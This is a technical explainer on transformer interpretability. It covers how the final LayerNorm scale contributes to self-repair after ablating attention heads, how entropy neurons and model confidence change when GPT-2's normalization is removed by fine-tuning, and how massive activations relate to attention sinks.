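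## Why does removing a component make the remaining logits larger?

When researchers ablate an attention head that was raising the correct token's logit, the logit usually falls by less than the head's measured contribution. They call this self-repair, and part of it comes from the final normalization. Removing the head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining components' contributions to the logits grow. This happens even if no later component changes its output.

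McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it doesn't require training with randomly removed activations. Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own contribution, measured at the original scale. If ablation reduces a head's contribution from 0.5 to zero but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

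Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in some last-layer attention heads of Pythia-1B, although they had expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it. Pythia models run the attention heads and the MLP in each layer in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after a last-layer head.

### How rescaling offsets the loss

Suppose an ablation changes a last-layer head's output from $c$ to $c'$, and nothing else in the stream changes. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the final scale before and after. Leaving biases aside, the correct token's logit was $\ell = w \cdot x / s$, and it becomes

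$$\ell' = \frac{w \cdot (x + c' - c)}{s'} = \frac{s}{s'}\left(\ell + \Delta a\right), \qquad \Delta a = \frac{w \cdot (c' - c)}{s}$$

Here $\Delta a$ is the change in the head's contribution at the original scale. Subtracting $\ell$ gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta a$$

The first term is the gain from rescaling. It depends on the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution. The second term is the expected loss, slightly magnified. If the logit is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and $s/s'$ is 1.02, the first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

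The logit can even rise if the scale falls by a larger percentage than the head's share of the logit. In the example, the head supplies 3.3% of the logit. If removing it shortened the stream by 5%, the logit would rise from 15 to $14.5/0.95 = 15.26$.

The normalization multiplies every gap between logits by the same factor, including gaps where a wrong token is ahead. It doesn't restore any information that the head supplied, so "repair" is a misleading word for this. Suppose that, before rescaling, the ablation lowers the correct token's logit to 14.5, while a wrong token to which the head contributed nothing stays at 16. With a ratio of 1.02, the two logits become 14.79 and 16.32, and the gap grows from 1.5 to 1.53. The correct token's logit has partly recovered, but its probability relative to the wrong token is slightly lower than it would have been without the rescaling.

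### Why ablation usually shortens the stream

Let $y$ be the final residual stream without the head's output $c$. Adding $c$ changes the stream's squared length by $2\,y \cdot c + \lVert c \rVert^2$, which includes a cross term, as with an entropy neuron. Zero ablation removes this amount, so the stream gets shorter unless $c$ points against $y$ strongly enough to make the total negative.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the outputs of useful heads tend to be aligned. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components are probably promoting it too, so their outputs point partly the same way. A resampled output from an unrelated text has about the same length but is unlikely to share this alignment, so it doesn't restore the length lost by removing the original output.

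Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. The full stream then has length 10.34. Zero ablation reduces it to 10, so the original stream is 1.034 times as long as the ablated one. Resampling, which here replaces the output with an unrelated vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest, reduces it to 10.05, for a ratio of 1.029. If the original output had also been at right angles to the rest, zero ablation would still have shortened the stream by 0.5%, but resampling wouldn't have changed its length.

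To check this on a real model, Rushing and Nanda ablated head L11H2, in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on a million tokens of its training data. They kept the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct token's logit.

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens on which the final scale fell |
|---|---|
| Output on an unrelated text (resample ablation) | 90.66% |
| Average output (mean ablation) | 98.75% |
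| Zeros (zero ablation) | 100% |

For another head in the same layer, zero ablation raised the correct token's logit on some tokens where the head had been helping. No attention or MLP layer comes after that head, so the change of scale must have caused the increase. Zero ablation can shorten the stream by around 5% in this layer, enough to cause this reversal.

### How much of self-repair comes from the scale?

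Rushing and Nanda found that, across many layers and models, the repair due to the LayerNorm scale averaged around 30% of the removed head's original contribution. They calculated this percentage for each token and, before averaging, set negative values to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. Their summary attributes "possibly 30%" of self-repair to LayerNorm, but the calculation divides by the head's contribution, not by total self-repair.

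Clipping also affects the 30% average. Because each token's value is capped at 100%, the average would be the same if the rescaling offset ten times the head's contribution on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Without clipping, a few tokens with tiny contributions produced values too extreme to interpret. Rushing and Nanda present the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

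Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measure the repair more exactly in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. Their prompts mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". They weakened or removed the attention heads that retrieve the correct name, aiming for a loss of about 0.8 logits in each of six Pythia models. They then split the repair into the responses of later components and the effect of the final scale. The figures below are in logits and refer to the gap between the two names.

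| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Total repair | Repair through the scale | Scale's share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.120 | 14% |
| 1B | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.045 | 4% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.028 | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.065 | 16% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.009 | 3% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.049 | 18% |

Most of the repair came from other components. In the 410M model, the largest part came from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict. They lowered it less when the signal for that name was weaker. In the 1B and 1.4B models, other attention heads contributed most of the repair.

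These shares are smaller than 30% partly because Gupta and colleagues measured the gap between two logits instead of a single logit. Rescaling increases each quantity in proportion to its size, so at a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.30 and a gap of 4 gains 0.08. The gap is a better measure of how the prediction changes, since the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The two studies also used different texts, and Rushing and Nanda looked only at the tokens where each head contributed most.

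The scale doesn't always help. When Gupta and colleagues removed more and more heads from GPT-2 XL, the scale's effect peaked at 0.21 logits. Beyond about 140 heads, it turned slightly negative, adding to the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found an even lower figure in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked chat models whether statements were true, then replaced the activations of the one or two neurons most responsible for the answer with their activations on a matching statement of the opposite kind, or pushed them further in that direction. Neurons in later layers that had opposed the model's answer then supported it. Rescaling can't cause this reversal because it divides by a positive number. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they checked.

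Ahmad and colleagues point out that this result doesn't carry over to ordinary ablation, because they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it. A large enough opposite signal makes the residual stream vector longer. For deletions, they still recommend a control that holds the scale fixed.

### By-product or specialized mechanism?

Rushing and Nanda came to see the part of self-repair due to LayerNorm as a side effect of ablation, though they at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. Removing any component with enough length in the right direction will produce this effect, whatever its function. The softmax inside attention can also compensate automatically. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that suppressing attention to one token shifts the weight to others. If two tokens carry the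 same information and each receives half the attention, blocking one leaves the head's output unchanged.

Entropy neurons use the same division by the scale, but they appear to be specialized for it. Replacing the divisor with a constant can't separate the two cases, because it eliminates both effects. Three other kinds of evidence can:

- **Where the component writes.** A head that promotes the correct token has a large effect with the scale held fixed, and the rescaling is an extra. An entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small has little effect left once the scale is fixed.
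- **What it costs to keep.** GPT-2's entropy neurons keep large output weights despite weight decay, which suggests that the rescaling itself lowers the loss.
- **What happens without an intervention.** A specialized neuron should change its activation on ordinary text in a way that improves the model's confidence. The by-product needs no such pattern.

By these criteria, GPT-2's entropy neurons look specialized and the heads in Rushing and Nanda's experiments do not. But the two can occur together when the ablated component is in an earlier layer. Stolfo and colleagues found that switching off an induction head in GPT-2 Small roughly halves the activation of entropy neuron 2378 on repeated text. That should shorten the residual stream and enlarge the logits through the final scale, but the effect would depend on a later neuron's response.

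The 30% figure can't distinguish these cases. Rushing and Nanda calculated the scale's part by subtracting the changes in later components' contributions from the total repair, so the remainder includes any change in scale that those components caused. One could separate the two effects by computing the new scale once with all later outputs frozen and once with them free to respond. The first result gives the passive effect, and the difference between the results gives the amount that later components add or remove. Rushing and Nanda ran the frozen version and still found a significant recovery, so at least some of the effect is passive.

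Holding the scale fixed also helps identify the components that respond to a removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed three heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of two-name prompt. The gap between the names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because backup heads took over. It then measured how much more each remaining head mattered after the removal. Rescaling had made unrelated heads look more important than they were. With every LayerNorm denominator held at its original value, their average increase fell below zero, while the eight known backup heads kept about 80% of theirs.

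### Choosing an ablation

Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, though the choice of ablation method matters more for some heads than for others. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, zero ablation changed the normalization scale far more than the other two methods did, while for another head all three changed it by similar amounts. Recording the scale before and after ablation is therefore safer than assuming that resampling hasn't changed it.

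Ahmad and colleagues show that zero ablation can also do more than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, does not indicate which statement the model is reading. An activation of 3 signals "false" because it is one unit below the midpoint. Setting the activation to zero puts it four units below, so later layers receive a "false" signal four times as strong as the natural one. Replacing the activation with the average of the two values, 4, would remove the signal without reversing it.

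Holding the normalization scale fixed removes the by-product, but it would also hide nearly all of an entropy neuron's effect. A researcher who doesn't yet know what a component does should therefore run the ablation twice, once with the scale fixed and once with it recomputed.

### What should happen with a fixed divisor

If the final normalization divides by a constant, $s$ and $s'$ are equal and the formula reduces to $\Delta\ell = \Delta a$. Any self-repair caused by changes in the final scale must then disappear. A last-layer head in a model built like Pythia would show no self-repair. Earlier heads could still show some, because removing them could still change the outputs of later heads and MLP layers.

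Baroni and colleagues came closest to testing this. In their GPT-2 Small without normalization, each head's effect on the correct logit was exactly the same whether the normalization scale was held fixed or recomputed. This confirms the algebra, but their method doesn't let later components respond. None of the studies described here, including this one, measured self-repair as a whole in a model without normalization.

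The result of such a measurement is hard to predict. Baroni and colleagues also fixed the divisors before every attention and MLP layer. In an ordinary model, removing a head can amplify the other signals that enter those layers. Fixed divisors prevent this, which could reduce self-repair by more than the final scale contributes. But fine-tuning might have changed how strongly later components respond.

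To find out, one could ablate the same heads on the same text in three models: the original, the one without normalization, and a control fine-tuned for just as long with its normalization intact. The final scale can't contribute to compensation in the model without normalization, so the useful comparison is how much later heads and MLP layers compensate in each model.

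## What happens to confidence control when normalization is removed?

Researchers have fine-tuned all four sizes of GPT-2 to run without normalization, with only a small increase in loss. The entropy neurons have almost no effect in the resulting models. GPT-2 Medium also became clearly more confident, but disabling its three strongest entropy neurons explains only about a quarter of the change. GPT-2 XL, whose entropy neurons were also disabled, ended up less confident than a comparable model that kept its normalization.

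### Replacing the divisors one at a time

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the varying divisors in GPT-2 Small's LayerNorm with constants. Constants might work almost as well, because the residual stream's standard deviation varies little from text to text, except at the first token and at end-of-document tokens. But replacing every divisor at once broke the model irreparably. Its loss stayed far above 20, while guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 10.8.

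Heimersheim therefore replaced the divisors gradually, training the model on web text between replacements. GPT-2 Small has 25 normalization layers: one before each of the 12 attention layers, one before each of the 12 MLP layers, and the final one. Heimersheim started with the layers before the MLPs. The next step was the inputs to the attention heads' queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, followed by the inputs to the values, which determine what it copies. The final normalization was replaced last. Early in the process, Heimersheim used a second, larger constant for the first token and, for the values, the end-of-document tokens. These exceptions were removed towards the end.

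The order in which the normalization layers are removed matters. The blog post version of *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* describes a trial that removed the final normalization first. The loss jumped and was still 3.138 after 400 training steps, whereas removing this layer last raised the loss only slightly. This could mean that the original model relies heavily on the varying scale applied by its final normalization. But the trial also skipped the usual initial fine-tuning with normalization in place, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that reliance.

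Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. They computed each constant from recent training batches instead of in advance, and added a penalty on variation in the final scale between tokens. The runs took 300 to 800 steps of about half a million tokens each. Training remained fragile, and exploding gradients ruined some runs, most often while the team was removing normalization from the value inputs.

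### What removal costs

Fine-tuning changes a model even if its normalization stays, so Baroni and colleagues trained a control for each model size, with the same number of steps and learning rates but normalization intact and no penalty. The table gives the change in loss, in nats, from the control or the original model to the normalization-free model. The Pile is a varied collection of text that includes a lot of computer code. The filtered version leaves out sequences containing tokens that never occur in the web text used for fine-tuning.

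| Model | Web text, from control | Web text, from original | Filtered Pile, from control | Filtered Pile, from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | −0.021 | +0.065 | +0.086 |
| Medium | +0.025 | −0.050 | +0.063 | +0.096 |
| Large | +0.014 | −0.024 | +0.008 | +0.081 |
| XL | +0.025 | −0.052 | +0.017 | +0.025 |

The normalization-free models beat the originals on web text only because they had extra training on it. The controls, which had the same extra training, did even better. On the filtered Pile, comparing the normalization-free models with the originals makes removal look more harmful than it is, because fine-tuning on web text also made the controls worse there. In GPT-2 Large, for example, fine-tuning accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between the normalization-free model and the original.

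Heimersheim's best GPT-2 Small without normalization had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for its control and 3.095 for the original model. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters, with the same training compute, would raise the loss by roughly 0.05.

The difference between the normalization-free models and the controls stayed about the same as fine-tuning continued, although Baroni and colleagues had expected it to close. In a blog post, they suggest that the missing normalization, the disabled entropy neurons and the removal procedure could all contribute to the gap.

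These figures combine the effects of removing the final normalization and removing all the others. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) makes it possible to separate them. Its method blends the usual output of each chosen normalization layer with the output of a fixed linear map, then gradually shifts the blend towards the map in all the chosen layers at once. The researchers made two versions of each GPT-2 model, one that kept the final normalization and one that did not.

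| Model | Loss on web text, final normalization kept | Loss on web text, all removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.058 | 3.069 | +0.010 |
| Medium | 2.755 | 2.772 | +0.017 |
| Large | 2.628 | 2.623 | −0.005 |
| XL | 2.514 | 2.531 | +0.016 |

Removing the final normalization raised the loss on web text by at most about 0.02 nats, so entropy neurons seem to reduce the loss by no more than that on average through the final scale. Their effect could be larger than this suggests, because a training penalty pulled the final scale towards a constant in both versions, which may already have weakened the neurons in the version that kept the layer.

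### The neurons keep their weights but lose their effect

When Heimersheim released the first model, a commenter on the blog post expected entropy neurons to disappear after enough training without normalization, and wondered whether the model could still regulate its confidence. Baroni and colleagues found that the neurons remained. They ranked neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium by the length of each neuron's output weights divided by its LogitVar, and neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original, the control and the normalization-free model. These neurons still wrote mainly to the directions with the smallest singular values.

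These neurons may no longer be useful, even though their weights survived. GPT-2 Medium trained for only 312 more steps after the team removed its final normalization. Assuming the usual form of weight decay, the team's settings would shrink a useless neuron's weights by less than 0.2% in that time. Testing the commenter's prediction would require a much longer run.

Setting the top three neurons to their average activations lowered entropy by more than 3% in the original GPT-2 Medium and by less in the control. It changed neither entropy nor loss in the normalization-free model.

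The setup almost guarantees this null result, because dividing by a constant leaves these neurons only their direct effect, which is close to zero. The result could have differed only if fine-tuning had changed the neurons or the unembedding enough to give the neurons a direct effect. The experiment confirms that this didn't happen and that these three neurons had no other way to influence the output. But the evidence that they regulate confidence in an ordinary model comes from ablating them in the original and control models.

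Baroni and colleagues add in their blog post that the neurons matter much less in the larger GPT-2 models, perhaps because those models' singular values decline more gradually.

### Do the disabled neurons explain the overconfidence?

The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions fell from 2.86 nats in the original model to 2.53 in the normalization-free model, a drop of 0.33. Ablating the top three neurons in the original model lowers entropy by a little over 3%, or about 0.09 nats, which is roughly a quarter of that drop.

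Calibration also got worse. The normalization-free model had an expected calibration error of 0.034. The 2025 version of the paper lists the original model's error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, because the confidence interval is given as 0.018 to 0.020. With that correction, the error rose by about 80%, rather than the eighteenfold increase implied by the printed value.

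The estimate of a quarter is rough. It leaves out the other entropy neurons and everything else that makes the final scale vary from token to token, including attention heads and earlier layers. A constant divisor removes all of these influences at once. A more informative test would replace only the final scale in the original model with its average, without fine-tuning, and measure the entropy, but none of these studies reports that measurement. The drop of 0.33 is also measured from the original model instead of the control, so it includes any change in confidence that fine-tuning alone would have caused.

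When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its average entropy matched that of the normalization-free model, at about 2.785 nats. Disabled entropy neurons could therefore account for the whole difference in average entropy between the control and the normalization-free model. But after the ablation, the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, almost as much as the 0.065 in the table above.

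Baroni and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence must have more complex causes than the disabled neurons. A simpler reading is that the normalization-free model predicts slightly worse. If two models have the same average entropy but one has a higher loss, that model is more overconfident, even if its confidence controls are intact. Models with the same average entropy could also differ greatly in entropy on individual tokens.

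In GPT-2 XL, the normalization-free model is less confident than the control. The team tested the three versions on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. The third row of the table shows the average loss minus the average entropy. A positive value means the model is overconfident on average.

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Control | Normalization-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
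| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

By the measure in the third row, fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.036 of the 0.041 increase in overconfidence. Calibration error rose only in the normalization-free model, which suggests that removing normalization had an effect, but the increase was just 0.003. Baroni and colleagues write that all their normalization-free models are significantly overconfident compared with their counterparts, but these figures support that only weakly for GPT-2 XL.

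A second problem in the text makes the XL result harder to interpret. The paper reports that, unlike in the smaller models, ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 XL made the model more confident. But ablating them in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy, which also means more confidence. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, and the error may be a reversed direction in the sentence about XL. If ablation lowered confidence in XL, its top neurons had been raising confidence on average, and disabling them would help explain why the normalization-free model is less confident than the control.

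### The penalty on the final scale

The normalization-free models differ from the controls in a second way. Throughout fine-tuning, Baroni and colleagues added this penalty to the normalization-free models' loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(s - \hat{s})^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is the final scale at each position and $\hat{s}$ is its average over the batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-document tokens. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 for GPT-2 Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL. The penalty made training more stable. An early version of the procedure without it worked for Small but not for the larger models.

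Entropy neurons work by making $s$ vary, and the penalty discourages that variation. In GPT-2 Medium, the penalty was already active during the first 188 steps, while the final normalization was still in place. Some of the change in confidence could therefore come from the penalty rather than from removing the normalization. Comparing with the control can't show whether it does, because the control had no penalty.

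The penalty could also have kept the model from learning a substitute. Lowering confidence by shrinking the readable part of the residual stream would shorten the whole stream, which the penalty discourages. Adding length in an unread direction would avoid the penalty. For example, if the readable part shrank from 10 to 8, adding 6 at right angles would restore the original length. An entropy neuron could supply that length, and ablating it would then change the penalty but not the logits. The team measured only the prediction loss and the entropy in its ablations, so it wouldn't have detected this.

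A control with the penalty but with normalization intact would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of removing normalization. Kanavalau and colleagues had similar models, which kept the final normalization and had a penalty on the final scale, but they don't report entropy or calibration. Heimersheim's models, which have no normalization and never had the penalty, provide another test. If they are just as overconfident, the penalty is not the main cause.

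### Does training push the logits up?

Kanavalau and colleagues describe another way in which a model could become overconfident. With the final normalization in place, lengthening the whole residual stream changes nothing, so training gets no direct benefit from a longer stream. With a constant divisor, making the stream 1% longer enlarges every logit by 1%, leaving biases aside. If the correct token's logit is ahead of all the others by $m$, and its probability is $p_y$, then

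$$\frac{dL}{d\log \lVert x \rVert} = \mathbb{E}[\ell] - \ell_y \le -(1 - p_y)\,m$$

The right-hand side is negative, so a longer stream lowers the loss. For example, if the logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the first token is correct, making the stream 1% longer lowers the loss by about 0.003. Kanavalau and colleagues call this pressure towards larger logits "logit chasing".

Researchers trained models with up to 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, and gradually removed normalization during training. Without the final normalization, the logits grew rapidly. A penalty that held the final scale near a fixed target largely prevented this growth.

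Baroni and colleagues' penalty provides less protection against logit growth because its target is the average scale of the current batch. If every position has the same final scale, the penalty is zero whether that scale is 5 or 50. The penalty makes the scales more alike across positions but does not fix their overall level, so the logits could still have grown during fine-tuning.

But larger logits don't necessarily mean overconfidence. The inequality applies only to tokens that the model gets right. In the same example, if the second token is correct, a 1% longer stream raises the loss by about 0.017. Averaged over many tokens, the derivative equals the average loss minus the average entropy. When the model becomes overconfident on its training text, the derivative turns positive and training pushes the stream to get shorter again. An ordinary model can also enlarge all its logits by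 increasing the final normalization's learned weight $\gamma$ or the unembedding weights.

Logit chasing should therefore cause lasting overconfidence mainly on text that the model predicts less well than its training text. This could apply to the GPT-2 models, since Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned them on web text and ran most of their tests on the filtered Pile. Logit chasing could also explain why GPT-2 Medium's confidence changed far more than GPT-2 XL's. Medium trained for 312 steps after it lost its final normalization, while XL trained for only 78, with a peak learning rate one sixth as high. But these are only two models, and they differ in many other ways. Comparing their logit sizes and calibration on web text before and after the removal would be a better test.

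### What could take over from the entropy neurons?

With a constant divisor, a single neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed pattern to the logits, so it can't rescale them in every context. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 0 in one context and 0, 2 and 4 in another. To shrink them by a fifth, the neuron would have to add −0.8, −0.4 and 0 in the first context and 0, −0.4 and −0.8 in the second, which are not multiples of the same pattern.

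Several other mechanisms could still lower confidence, though nobody has looked for them in these models:

- **Attention heads.** A head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight that depends on the context. A head in the last layer that attends to its own position could subtract a variable share of what it finds there. Each head in GPT-2 Small writes to at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, so several heads would have to cooperate.
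- **Groups of MLP neurons.** Many neurons that respond to different candidate tokens could each become less active when the context is uncertain.
- **Token frequency neurons.** These add a fixed pattern to the logits, which favours common or rare tokens. They don't depend on the final scale, so they should keep working.

Token frequency neurons would be the easiest to check because researchers already have a method for finding them. If these neurons became more active after normalization was removed, the model would be compensating for part of the confidence control it lost.

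### Losses in the millions

The normalization-free GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few texts. Three samples out of 10,000 raised its average loss on the unfiltered Pile to 130, compared with about 2.5 for the original and the control. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, and the 99.9th percentile of token loss was also similar in the two models.

Two of the three samples contain computer code and the third begins with a legal text. In each, the loss first passed 50 at a form feed, tab or line break that came right after another line break. Baroni and colleagues note that these tokens or combinations of tokens never appeared in the fine-tuning text. In one sample, the loss jumped from 11 to about 600,000 between one token and the next, and it stayed above 6,000 for every later token the team lists. The highest losses reached the millions. If the three samples account for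 all the excess, their roughly 3,000 tokens averaged a loss of about 400,000.

An ordinary model can't realistically produce such large losses, because normalization limits the gap between any two logits. The loss on a token is at most the largest gap between its logit and any other, plus 10.8. In GPT-2 XL, whose residual stream has 1,600 entries, a gap of a million would require two folded unembedding rows to be about 25,000 apart, ignoring biases. If a constant divisor replaces normalization, a residual stream vector with an extremely large norm can produce that gap.

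The idea that the missing limit allowed the failure is an inference. The missing inner normalization may also have contributed. In an ordinary model, normalization keeps each layer's input at a roughly standard size however long the stream gets. Without it, an unusually long stream gives a layer an unusually large input, the layer can in turn add a larger output than usual, and the growth can build up over GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

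Removing the limit doesn't always cause this failure. Kanavalau and colleagues removed all normalization from GPT-2 XL, and the resulting model had an average loss of 2.65 on the Pile. Their penalty with a fixed target may have kept the stream from growing, or the gradual transition may have helped. The role of the limit could be tested by restoring the division by $s$ at the end of Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 XL and running the three samples again. If the missing limit caused the failure, the losses would fall to an ordinary range. Any tokens the model still predicted badly would indicate how much damage came from the inner layers.

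The filtered Pile excludes this kind of text because its filter removes every sequence containing a token missing from the web text. The small drops in performance in the first table therefore apply to text that resembles the fine-tuning data.

### Beyond GPT-2

In 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they narrowed this to the claim that normalization is not essential for comparable performance in the models they tested. In their conference slides, they still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question and ask whether removal works "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)". This wording suggests that they have had some success with Pythia, which they had started but not finished working on when they wrote their blog post.

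Other work has extended the method to different architectures, but not to larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies it to a model about the size of GPT-2 Small whose attention uses sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalization layers raised the loss on web text by only 0.009. But the original model did not get the 5,000 extra steps of fine-tuning that the modified one did, so the increase could be larger relative to an equally trained control.

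Of the models discussed here, only the TinyStories models of Kanavalau and colleagues started with RMSNorm, the type of normalization used in Llama models. With all normalization phased out and the fixed-target penalty in place, their losses were 0.8% to 1.8% higher than those of ordinary models. The normalization faded during the original training, so there was little pressure for these models to develop entropy neurons. It would be useful to know whether they learned another way to regulate confidence.

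GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, appears to be the largest language model that anyone has converted this way. The effect on confidence may well differ in newer models. In Gemma 2B, for example, less than half of the entropy neurons' effect acts through the final scale, so a normalization-free version should keep much of their influence, unless fine-tuning removes it.

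## Why does the first token have such a large norm, and do attention sinks need it?

In many language models, the residual stream has a much larger norm at the first token than at other positions. In GPT-2 Medium it reaches about 3,600, which Baroni and colleagues put at close to ten times the norm elsewhere. The large norm usually comes from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates. In the same models, many attention heads give the first token much of their attention regardless of its meaning, which makes it an attention sink. Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, and in trained models the activations help create the sinks. But researchers have also trained models with many sinks and much smaller activations, so sinks don't need the large norm.

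Entropy neurons exploit the division in the final normalization layer, but here the division that matters is in the normalization layers before attention. In the Llama and Qwen models examined in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), late layers cancel the massive activations before the output. The final normalization also scales each position separately, so a large norm at the first token couldn't directly change the model's confidence at later tokens.

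### Why a head needs somewhere harmless to attend

An attention head computes three vectors at each position from the normalized residual stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$, which can be $t$ itself or any earlier position, is

$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The head then adds up the values, weighted by $a_{tj}$, and writes the result to the residual stream. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head can't attend to nothing, even when no earlier token is relevant.

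Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and, to save memory, let it attend only to the most recent 1,024. Perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters much more than their meaning. They suggest that heads put spare attention on the first tokens because every later token can attend to them.

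A sink can also make a head's output smaller. Suppose the first token gets 80% of the attention and has a value close to zero. The other tokens then share 20% of the attention instead of 100%, so the output is about a fifth of what it would be without the sink. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the effect of a large coordinate in RMSNorm, because in both cases one large term in the denominator shrinks everything else.

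*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the special token that marks the start of the text. That special token has the shortest value vector, so the head then adds very little to the residual stream.

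Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks protect deep models from mixing information too much. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, so after many layers the positions could become hard to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. This fits their explanation, but a prompt without the start token is also unlike the model's training data, which could itself make the model less stable.

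### How an early layer creates the massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues count each attention layer and each MLP layer as a separate block, so Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. The MLP in block 4 adds extreme values to a few coordinates of the first token's residual stream. Later blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates, so the extreme values persist until block 62 adds nearly opposite values. In Qwen3 8B, the extreme values appear at block 14 of 72 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, although in Qwen2.5 7B two blocks contribute.

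The MLP layers in these models multiply two linear functions of their normalized input $\tilde{h}$, after passing one of them through a function called SiLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h}) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\tilde{h}) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\tilde{h}\right)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For tokens that develop massive activations in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it changes so little that one can ignore it. Each output is then a quadratic function of the input, and in the affected coordinates a single direction $u$ dominates that function. Output coordinate $i$ is therefore approximately

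$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h})_i \approx g_i\,(u \cdot \tilde{h})^2 = g_i\,d\,\cos^2(u, \tilde{h})$$

where $u$ has length 1, $g_i$ is a large constant fixed by the weights, and $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The second step holds because normalization gives $\tilde{h}$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$.

Squaring makes the layer very selective. Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096, so the cosine between a random input direction and $u$ is typically about 1/64, which gives an output of about $g_i$. A cosine of 0.5 gives an output 1,024 times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $u$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

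The first token triggers this because it can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. Training can shape that map to point the result towards $u$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models by placing each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text. In every model, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations there, but rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks sometimes do, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

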